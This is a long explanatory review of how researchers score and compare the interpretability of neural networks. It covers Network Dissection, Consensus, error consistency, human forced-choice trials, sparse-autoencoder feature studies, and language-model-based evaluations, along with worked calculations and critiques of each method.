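Consensus requires a large group of networks but no labelled objects. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) used 81 networks trained to classify images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 85 trained to identify bird species. Several of these researchers also wrote the survey that lists the approach.

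They explained every network's output on every image with two methods. LIME hides random patches of a photograph and fits its linear model to the resulting outputs, so each coefficient shows how much a patch matters. SmoothGrad measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, repeats this on slightly noisy copies of the image and averages the results. For each image, the researchers rescaled the explanations and averaged them over the committee. A network's score was the average similarity between its explanations and these committee averages.

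For LIME, they measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. If the squares of the numbers in each list add up to one, multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the cosine. Suppose a photograph has three patches: a dog's head, its body and the grass. The committee's average explanation is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A network with the explanation (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Another network, with the explanation (0, 0.6, 0.8), relies mostly on the grass and scores 0.36.

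They compared the results for five networks with a ranking from Network Dissection and with a small study of people's preferences:

| Network | Rank in Network Dissection | Consensus score (LIME) | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 2 | 0.849 | 1.715 |
| ResNet152 | 1 | 0.846 | 1.625 |
| VGG16 | 3 | 0.821 | 1.585 |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 0.734 | 1.170 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 0.594 | 0.840 |

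SmoothGrad put the five in the same order as LIME. The only disagreement with Network Dissection concerned the top two, which Consensus barely separates.

In the preference study, people saw explanations of two networks' outputs and chose the one that better revealed the network's reasoning. The explanations came from LIME or SmoothGrad, which had also been used to produce the Consensus scores, so the study wasn't an independent check of those scores. Participants also didn't predict any outputs, and Hase and Bansal had found no evidence that people predict better with explanations they rate more highly.

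In the Consensus paper, Li and colleagues write that they do not directly evaluate interpretability, and they call the correlation with it "coincidental". Their survey is less careful and presents Consensus as a way of evaluating a model's interpretability.

The score directly measures conformity. If most of the committee recognised trains partly by the rails, a network that did the same would score well, and one that used only the train would lose points, although its reasons would be at least as easy to follow. Li and colleagues admit that they included only well-known networks with good performance, which may bias the results. But they found that the choice among such networks matters little. When they scored 16 ResNets with 20 random committees, the results had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ones.

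Some evidence also suggests that the committee's average reflects more than a tendency the networks share. On the bird photographs, it matched the hand-drawn outlines of the birds better than any single network's explanations did. But each of those photographs has one main object, and on a few images with more objects, the average did not always match the labelled objects.

### Errors on unusual images

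The remaining approach compares the mistakes that networks and people make. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of images that were distorted or otherwise unlike a network's usual training data. They also tested networks on the same images.

Counting agreements is not enough, because a person and a network that are both usually right will agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose each classifies 100 images and gets 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, which makes 68 agreements by chance. If they agree on 84, that is 16 of the 32 possible agreements beyond chance, which gives a score of 0.5 on a common scale called Cohen's kappa. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduces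 the term "error consistency" for this kind of comparison, explains that the few errors are the most informative, because both getting an easy image right reveals little about whether they used the same strategy.

Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets, but their errors still differed substantially from people's. Networks trained on ten to a thousand times as many images often made errors more like people's, so a ranking by this score would tend to favour networks with more training data.

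Geirhos and colleagues presented this as a comparison of human and machine vision. Li and colleagues connected it to interpretability, and consider partial consistency with human recognition a general sign that a network is interpretable. This view has some merit. If a network makes the same mistakes as people, someone who assumes that it recognizes things as they do will predict many of its outputs, which is what forward simulation tests.

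But people can also learn to predict errors they would never make. A network that labelled every sketch of an animal a dog would have very low error consistency, yet anyone could predict its answers after seeing a few of them. A network and a person can also make the same mistake for different reasons. Both may mistake a blurred wolf for a dog, the person because of its shape and the network because of the colour of its fur. The score would count this as agreement, even though the person would be wrong about why the network made the mistake.

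### Why a score needs a faithful explanation

Researchers can calculate error consistency from the networks' outputs alone, without generating explanations. The Pointing Game and Consensus both start from explanations, so Li and colleagues insist on a faithful explanation method before any comparison.

If a method always outlined the main object in a photograph, whatever the network computed, every network would succeed at the Pointing Game and match the committee perfectly. Li and colleagues cite a test with randomised coefficients that revealed a similar fault in some methods. A method might also be faithful for one architecture and misleading for another, so a difference between two networks' scores could come entirely from the method.

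This creates a problem for the Pointing Game in particular. With GoogLeNet on COCO, the gradient method scored 42.6% and contrastive Excitation Backprop scored 53.8%. Zhang and colleagues took such differences as evidence that their method was better. To compare networks instead, we have to use the same method on each and take differences in score as evidence about the networks. But a low score may mean that the network relies on something other than the object, or that it relies on the object and the map is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the score alone, so they need separate evidence that the method is faithful.

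Li and colleagues review several ways to test whether an explanation is faithful to the network. One is to remove pixels from an image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and check that the network's confidence drops quickly. Critics reply that an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so confidence might drop for that reason alone. Another way is to train a network for which the right explanation is known in advance. Researchers put a small yellow square in the corner of some training images and give all of them the same label, so that the network learns to output this label whenever it detects the square. A faithful method should then highlight the square.

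The planted square also shows that the Pointing Game doesn't measure understanding, even when the explanation is faithful. A faithful map that highlights the square would count as a miss because the square isn't on the labelled object, while an unfaithful map that highlights the object would count as a hit. Yet the network's reason is easy to understand even though it is the wrong one, as with the classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. With a faithful method, the Pointing Game measures whether a network relies on the object it is meant to recognise.

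Network Dissection depends on faithfulness in a different way. Bau and colleagues read the values of each unit directly while the network processes an image, so there is no separate method that could misreport them, although Li and colleagues describe Network Dissection as based on CAM, a method that produces heat maps. The unit's label is an explanation, though, and it can be inaccurate. In the earlier example, four-fifths of the pixels where the lamp unit fired were not lamps, so someone who relied on the label "lamp detector" would often be wrong about when the unit fires. The count of detectors also doesn't show whether later layers use them, and a network could have detectors for a hundred concepts but base its decisions on a few units that match none of them.

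### What speaks for the scores

The main argument for these scores is that they take little computation and anyone can repeat them. Network Dissection runs the labelled images through a network once, with no further training. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet again from different random starting points, it reached similar scores each time. They call the overlap an objective score that is comparable across networks. It is objective in the sense that anyone who uses the same images and the same cut-off will get the same count. But repeating the calculation can't show whether a higher count means that people understand the network better.

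Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose several computed scores for comparing explanation methods, though they doubt that a general benchmark for all methods is possible. They want researchers to use the scores to choose a few explanations worth testing on people, which would make user studies cheaper without replacing them. Even a crude score can save time this way, provided researchers who use it rarely discard the explanations that would have helped people most.

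Li and colleagues also argue that the existing scores are "largely aligned" for popular architectures. Results for the five networks in the Consensus paper support this, but the Pointing Game fits less well. Network Dissection and Consensus both rank VGG above GoogLeNet, while the Pointing Game ranks GoogLeNet higher when used with Zhang and colleagues' contrastive method. The comparison is rough because the networks in these studies were not all trained the same way.

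Even where the scores agree, the reason may be that they all rise with accuracy. Across the 81 ImageNet networks, the correlation between accuracy and the Consensus score was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad. On the bird photographs it was about 0.9. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to do better when reused for a new task, recognising human actions. AlexNet, which comes last in every column of the table of five networks, is also much less accurate than the newest of them. If accuracy explains most of the agreement, a bank or hospital could learn nearly as much from an accuracy test as from these scores.

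Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that Network Dissection was the first framework they know of for comparing interpretability across models. But their later trials with people suggest that matching human concepts and being interpretable do not always go together.

Comparing networks of similar accuracy is a more demanding test of the scores. Among the ImageNet networks, DPN68 classified 76.6% of images correctly and EfficientNetB0 75.4%. With LIME as the explanation method, DPN68 had the higher Consensus score, 0.849 to 0.727. With SmoothGrad, whose scores are on a different scale, EfficientNetB0 scored higher, 0.0355 to 0.0297. The ranking of these two networks therefore depends on the explanation method.

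## Ranking vision models by human trials

None of these computed scores tests understanding directly. If a network is too large to trace, a direct test has to use a smaller task that still has right answers. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed such a task for single units in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and other researchers later used it to rank whole networks.

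### Two photographs and one unit

Each trial concerns one unit. One side of the screen shows nine images that excite the unit strongly, meaning that it produces high values for them, and the other shows nine images for which its values are lowest. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant has to choose the one that excites the unit. If the exciting images all show dogs' snouts and only one of the new photographs does, the choice is easy. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The task is a kind of forward simulation in which people predict the response of a unit inside the network instead of the network's output.

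Borowski and colleagues wanted to test synthetic images, a popular kind of post-hoc explanation. A program makes each image by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's value. The researchers included real photographs only as a baseline, but they worked better. Ten people who judged units from GoogLeNet chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and not much more than half the time with no reference images. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts and laypeople did about equally well. Accuracy with photographs rose from 73% when people saw a single exciting image to 91% when they saw nine images of each kind.

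Three participants said that the images that excited the unit least had been important to their choices. Borowski and colleagues said they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

The task measures a unit's interpretability as the share of people who choose correctly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that many everyday concepts have no necessary and sufficient conditions. If interpretability is one of them, researchers can still measure what people judge to be interpretable.

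### From nine networks to 835

Few studies compare whole models. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) criticizes researchers for putting almost all their effort into explanation methods and little into studying how interpretable the models are.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the forced-choice task to compare nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They drew 84 units at random from each network and collected answers on Mechanical Turk until 30 people had judged each unit.

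Zimmermann and colleagues had some reason to expect that larger networks would be easier to understand, because a network with more units can give each concept its own unit. But with photographs as the explanation, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. Most of the differences were not significant, and no network did better than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. They had set 10 percentage points as the smallest difference they would consider practically relevant. People did not score higher on more accurate networks, or on networks whose errors were more like people's. The finding about errors counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that human-like errors are a sign of interpretability.

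The 80% accuracy also depended on an easy task. For two networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme new photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the unit's values. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. The units that people had found easiest did not always stay easiest. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but they had learned much less about how it responds to other images.

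These trials cost about $12,000, and testing every unit in GoogLeNet alone would have cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Suppose the first of two new photographs has an average similarity of 0.6 to the exciting images and 0.3 to the unexciting ones, a difference of 0.3. The second averages 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of −0.1. The program converts the gap between these differences, 0.4, into a probability that the first photograph is the exciting one. A unit's score is the average probability given to the right answer over 20 trials.

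The program's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units, close to the most that the noise in the human data would allow. The researchers then used the program to pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the untested units. New participants did better than usual on the high-scoring units and worse on the low-scoring ones. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) had found that metrics computed without people did not reflect what makes explanations useful to people. The 2024 program may have succeeded because it does the same task as the participants.

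With the program, Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. When they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as its accuracy rose. They suspect that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

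Even before training, the ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A unit can therefore score highly because it does something simple, even if it doesn't help the model recognise anything.

### Answering without the exciting images

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues argue that participants can answer the forced-choice task correctly without knowing what excites the unit. If the unexciting images all show corn and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can just choose the other photograph.

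To find out how much this matters, Colin and colleagues repeated the trials for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The second is a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and processes them together. They kept the unexciting images but replaced the exciting ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what excites the unit. If the task measured only whether people recognise what excites a unit, participants should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

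Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each network's own baseline reverses the order:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score without informative exciting images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |

Colin and colleagues give the margins as 23 and 27. The printed figures yield 26.4 for ViT-B/32, which rounds to 26, so they may have calculated the margin from an unrounded score slightly above 80%. The difference doesn't change the ranking.

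A reasonable alternative to subtraction is to assume that some participants recognise what excites a unit and always answer correctly, while the rest do only as well as people did without the informative images. For ResNet-50, 57.5% of participants would have to recognise it, because 57.5% plus 60% of the remaining 42.5% makes 83%. For ViT-B/32, the same calculation gives 56.9%. ResNet-50 is then barely ahead, and a rounding error in the published 80% for ViT-B/32 could change the order again.

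The control experiment is therefore good evidence that raw scores on this task are not comparable across networks, but much weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable of the two. Both the original gap and the reversed one are well under 10 points. The automated score has the same weakness as the human trials, because the program also compares each new photograph with the unexciting images.

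Engineers usually want to know what a unit responds to. Someone who knows only that it doesn't respond to corn can't tell them that, though knowing what a unit ignores is arguably part of understanding it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Testing single units creates another problem, because a unit may respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how a network can represent more concepts than it has units, though the concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. Networks differ in how much they mix concepts this way, so comparing them by their units alone can hide differences between them, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

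For the 2026 comparison, Colin and colleagues tested internal features, which are patterns of activity that may spread over many units. They found these features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that each learn a long list of patterns and try to rebuild a layer's activity from only a few of them at a time.

Suppose a layer has two units. Dogs excite only the first, grass excites only the second, and wheels excite both equally. When both units have a value of 1, the image might contain a dog on grass or a wheel. If the autoencoder can use only one pattern at a time, it will identify a wheel. This separates wheels from dogs and from grass, which nobody could do by looking at either unit alone, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the image contains a dog on grass.

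The real autoencoders were much larger. For most of the models, the list contained 7,680 patterns, ten times the number of units in the layer, and the autoencoder could use 38 of them for each image patch.

Researchers disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work. The automated score from 2024 did not differ systematically between a network's original units and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study networks' internal mechanisms, casts doubt on whether sparse autoencoders help locate variables that researchers already know a network uses. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the features include duplicates and hidden mixtures of concepts.

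Colin and colleagues found that their autoencoders captured between 71% and 90% of the variation in the models' activity. When they retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, about half of the features in two of the models and 84% in another had a close match among the new features. Leaving out the unmatched features changed no model's score on the main task by more than 3.3 points out of 100.

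### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Testing every internal feature would have been too expensive, so Colin and colleagues chose the ones that mattered most to each model's decisions. They trained a linear classifier on top of each model and, for each of 559 photographs from different categories, selected the three features that contributed most to the classification. They used the same photographs for every model, which gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

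In each trial, participants saw a synthetic image that activates the feature and nine photographs that activate it strongly. Beside each photograph was a heat map showing where the feature responds. Participants could not succeed by elimination, because there were no images that don't activate the feature and no pair of answers to choose between.

In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. To score a click, the researchers made a heat map of that photograph and calculated two numbers:

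- p, the share of pixels with a value no higher than the value at the clicked point
- m, the share of pixels with a value no higher than the map's average

If the clicked point is at or above the average, the score is:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

If the clicked point is below the map's average, the score is 0.5 × p ÷ m, where p is the share of pixels cooler than that point and m is the share of pixels below average. Suppose a feature responds to a dog's ears, so the map is hot in a small area and m = 0.8. Someone clicks near an ear, at p = 0.95. This point is above average, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.875. A click on the dog's back at p = 0.6 would score 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375.

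Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance on every map, which is supposed to put all models on one scale. But 0.5 is the score for clicking on a point of average heat, not for clicking at random. On the dog's map, 80% of random clicks would land below the average heat and the other 20% above it, with average scores of 0.25 and 0.75. Random clicking would therefore score 0.35. It would score 0.5 only if half the pixels were above average. Models with small, concentrated hot areas thus have a lower chance score than the others. Those models mostly ranked highest anyway, so correcting for this would probably widen their lead.

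People might also score well by clicking the main object in the photograph, a shortcut like pointing to the centre in the Pointing Game. The instructions warned participants that the feature might not involve the main object. Colin and colleagues do not report a version of their control experiment for this task, such as showing people uninformative images before they clicked, so it is unclear how much of a model's score this shortcut could explain.

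In the other task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, they used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to measure how well each description matched small crops of the nine photographs, taken from where the feature responded most strongly. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, with chance at about 0.19. For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking whether people interpret an explanation consistently, but they would use Cohen's kappa.

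### Six models and 377 participants

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised, meaning they learned from images with category labels. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that people adapt for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All except ViT-S are similar in size.

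The researchers recruited about 440 people through Prolific and analysed some 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives each model's median scores, with the clicking score multiplied by 100, and its average confidence:

| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
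| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on all three measures of understanding, and the differences were significant. A related study by the same group, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), also found supervised models more interpretable than foundation models.

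The models ranked in largely the same order on each measure. Those with higher clicking scores also tended to have more plausible descriptions (a correlation of 0.84) and more agreement between people (0.82). This is some evidence that the models can be placed on a common scale, because clicking and writing are very different tasks and the researchers scored them in different ways. If a quirk in the heat-map formula had produced the ranking, the descriptions would probably not have given nearly the same one.

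Confidence did not follow the other measures. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Ratings had been just as poor a guide in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of the models that might explain the ranking. Models whose features responded in small, confined areas scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicking and 0.99 for plausibility. People can point at or name something in a small area more easily than they can work out what the regions of a feature spread across half the picture have in common. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicking. Models also did better if they grouped things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider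 than like grass. Matching people's finer judgements, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, made no clear difference.

### How far the ranking holds

With only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Colin and colleagues report in their paper's title that interpretability is uncorrelated with capability, but the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, about the same size as the one Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks. It wasn't significant because there were so few models. The results are compatible with no relation, and also with a moderate tendency for more capable models to be harder to understand. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their study has little statistical power, and that they don't know whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist at larger sizes.

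The clicking scores also depend on the method that produced the heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with maps from another method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. SigLIP and DINOv2 stayed in the bottom two but swapped places. So the clicks support ranking ViT-B first and SigLIP and DINOv2 in the bottom two, but they don't support an order for the three models in between.

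CLIP graded the descriptions but is also one of the ranked models, which could bias the ranking. To check, the researchers graded all the descriptions again with six other models. Both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models every time, and SigLIP always came last, even when SigLIP was the grader. CLIP dropped below both DINO models when BLIP was the grader. Both supervised models also came first on the agreement measure, which doesn't use CLIP.

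All the results come from each model's last layer, and it is unclear whether earlier layers would give the same order. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that units in the later layers of two CLIP networks were much easier to understand than those in the earlier layers, while most other networks showed no such pattern. A ranking based on whole networks might therefore place CLIP lower. Another complication is that their automated scores from 2024 rose, on average, through most of a network's depth and then fell in the last tenth.

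Even a reliable ranking would cover only what internal features respond to. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes explanations of what makes a neuron respond from explanations of how its response affects the model's output, and notes that testing the second kind will need different methods. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered to the classification, but they did not ask participants how those features affected it. Someone might correctly find and name all three features chosen for the label "traffic light" without knowing how much each one contributed, how earlier layers produced it, or what the other features added. Researchers would still need a forward simulation test on the model's labels to learn whether people can predict its decisions.

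## Language models in place of the human reader

Trials with people, like those of Colin and colleagues, are slow and expensive. A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, can read an explanation and answer questions about it much faster and more cheaply, so researchers have started using language models in place of human participants. But the 2017 definition requires a model to be understandable to a human, so results from a language model are evidence of interpretability only if people would understand the same things.

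### Predicting a neuron from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to describe every neuron (a single unit) in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion coefficients. It has 307,200 neurons, so they gave the work to GPT-4, a much larger language model. For each neuron, they followed four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on many passages of text and record the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word).
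2. Show GPT-4 the passages that activated the neuron most, and have it write a short description. One example, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

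The third step is a forward simulation test in which GPT-4 is the participant and the neuron's activation is the output to predict.

Suppose the description refers to films and the text is "The film won an Oscar". The real activations on the five words are 0, 8, 2, 0 and 10, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 5. The correlation is 0.83. Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real values would score about 0.

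Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) add that scores fell in deeper layers and dropped sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger networks.

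Larger networks would rank lower if the score were used to measure interpretability. But a neuron may score low because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, because the neuron responds to several unrelated things that no short description can cover, or because GPT-4 had a good description and failed to apply it.

Bills and colleagues got much higher scores from weighted mixtures of neurons than from single neurons by adjusting the weights step by step to raise the score. In layer 10, the mixtures averaged 0.718 and single neurons 0.147. But they had chosen the mixtures to match GPT-4's predictions, so the high average doesn't show that people would understand them equally well.

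The researchers also worried that a description might help GPT-4 through wording that meant nothing to people. To check, they asked people to judge the descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. This is some evidence that GPT-4 and people read the descriptions in the same way. The evidence would be stronger if people had used the descriptions to predict activations, since ratings were a poor guide to prediction in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

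### Other ways to score a description

A description may predict when a neuron fires without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

To test a neuron's effect, Bills and colleagues replaced its real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much the network's output changed:

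score = 1 − (change with predicted activations ÷ change with the neuron's average activation)

If the predicted activations changed the output by 0.04 and the average activation changed it by 0.10, the score would be 0.6. This test takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) was less favourable. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all text about a concept and on nothing else. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates. The paper also found little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects on the network that the descriptions implied.

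Later researchers gave the language model easier tasks than predicting a number for every token. In detection, it reads a description and decides which passages activate the neuron or internal feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a description can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection if it gives the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the feature. The paper also introduces surprisal scoring, which measures whether a description helps a language model predict the text of the passages that activate the feature.

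These scores are hard to compare across studies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variation to choices about how to produce and score the descriptions. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *CIRCUIT INSIGHTS*, object that using language models this way explains one black box with another. Their method describes some features directly from a network's coefficients, without a language model, but they still used one to judge the descriptions.

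### One test for every model class

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to test whole models instead of single neurons. It focused on AI agents, here meaning language models that analyse data by choosing statistical tools, running them and drawing conclusions. Such an agent usually sees a trained model as printed text, such as an equation or a list of questions, so the paper measured how well a language model could answer questions about a trained model from that text alone.

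For each test, they generated synthetic data from a known formula, trained the model on it and gave the printed result to GPT-4o together with a question. They marked the answer right or wrong, allowing a small margin for numerical answers. The share of correct answers is the "agent interpretability score". They wrote 200 tests in six groups:

| Group | Tests | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
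| Feature attribution | 32 | Which feature matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What does the model predict for this input? |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | How much does the prediction change if this feature rises by one? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Which input would produce this output? |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Does a prediction take ten operations or fewer? |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | What does the model predict when the data follow a curve or have thresholds? |

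One of their examples is a linear model trained by ridge regression. The data came from the formula y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus random noise, with a third feature, x₂, that had no effect. The trained model's printed form included this equation:

y = 2.98 × x₀ + 1.97 × x₁ + 0.03 × x₂ + 0.01

To predict the output when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0, the language model only had to calculate 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. It passed this test and two others, but failed one called "counterfactual target", in which it had to find the value of x₀ that would give an output of 8.50. The equation is enough to find this value, since (8.50 − 0.01) ÷ 2.98 is about 2.85. Singh and colleagues suggest that an equation is hard to work backwards from, whereas a decision tree displays its possible outputs in its leaves.

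The example is inconsistent, though. Singh and colleagues give 2.18 as the correct value of x₀, but for that value the printed equation predicts about 6.5, not 8.50. The mismatch may have arisen because they simplified the example by presenting tests from different models as if they all concerned one. If the test used these numbers, a language model that solved the equation correctly would have failed. Across all the models they tried, the pass rate for this test was 25%, compared with 90% for a simple prediction.

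### New models designed for the score

Singh and colleagues also used the score to design models. A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, repeatedly rewrote a model's program and checked its accuracy on 65 datasets and its score on 43 of the tests. Nine runs produced 467 new models. The researchers then scored the models on the other 157 tests, which the agents had not seen.

TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, was the most accurate of the standard models, at 0.16 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), but its interpretability score was only 0.17. Ordinary least squares, the simplest form of linear regression, scored 0.69 for interpretability, and a small decision tree scored 0.66, but both were much less accurate. HingeEBM, one of the new models, scored 0.71 for interpretability and 0.19 on the accuracy scale. Its interpretability score was higher than that of ordinary least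 squares by about three questions out of 157.

The new models also helped agents with real analyses. On BLADE, a collection of 13 datasets with research questions, four agents each worked with standard tools and then with a package of ten new models. GPT-4o marked the agents' work out of ten by comparing it with analyses by human experts. The average rose from 4.4 to 7.5 (73%) for the weakest agent and from 8.1 to 8.7 (8%) for the strongest. Prompts that pointed the agents to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. One agent fell from 7.9 to 7.7 on one dataset in Singh and colleagues' table, although they write that all four agents improved on all 13. The large overall gains suggest that the score measures something useful to agents.

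The score is attractive mainly because it applies to every model class. A share of correct answers means the same for a tree as for a linear model, unlike a count of nodes or coefficients. The score is also much cheaper than human trials. Singh and colleagues estimate that anyone could repeat their Claude Code experiments with three months of a $100 subscription, far less than Zimmermann and colleagues spent on theirs.

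The score still depends on the mix of questions. If the test had more counterfactual questions and fewer simple predictions, models that make it easier to work backwards would rank higher. The bank had the same problem when it had to weight clerks' needs against auditors' needs.

### An equation that leaves out part of the model

HingeEBM's high score is less impressive than it looks, because its printed form does not show the whole model. HingeEBM first fits a set of straight-line segments to each feature. If these leave enough of the variation unexplained, an explainable boosting machine corrects the predictions. The printed form, which is headed "Ridge Regression", omits this correction and reduces the segments to one slope per feature.

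In one example, the formula that generated the data has a slope for x₂ of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below zero. HingeEBM's printed equation gives x₂ a single slope of about 1.54. When x₂ is −2 and the other features are 0, the printed equation gives about −3.2, while the data-generating formula gives −0.6. Singh and colleagues say the hidden part of the model captures the change in slope, so the model's prediction should be much closer to −0.6. Someone who calculated perfectly from the printed equation would therefore predict the model's output badly.

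HingeEBM's accuracy and interpretability results may also come partly from different components. The researchers measured accuracy on real datasets, where the hidden correction can help, but interpretability on synthetic ones, where the printed part may often be enough. For eight of the ten new models they highlight, the coding agent optimised the display separately from the predictor. By Rudin and colleagues' argument, an equation that only approximates the predictor is a separate explanation and must sometimes be wrong.

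### Would people do as well?

Singh and colleagues measure what they call interpretability to agents. They ran no trials with people, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how well this measures interpretability to people.

Language models and people probably differ in which models they find easy to simulate. A language model can read a printed tree with 2,047 nodes in seconds, while a person would need hours. Software usually shows people an explainable boosting machine as a set of curves, which they can take in at a glance, but GPT-4o received only text, so the explainable boosting machine's score of 0.49 is little evidence of how well people would do with the curves. In Slack's experiment, people simulated decision trees more accurately than logistic regression, whereas with GPT-4o, ordinary least squares scored slightly higher than the small tree. These results don't contradict each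 other, because the models and questions were different, but they don't support the idea that GPT-4o ranks models as people do.

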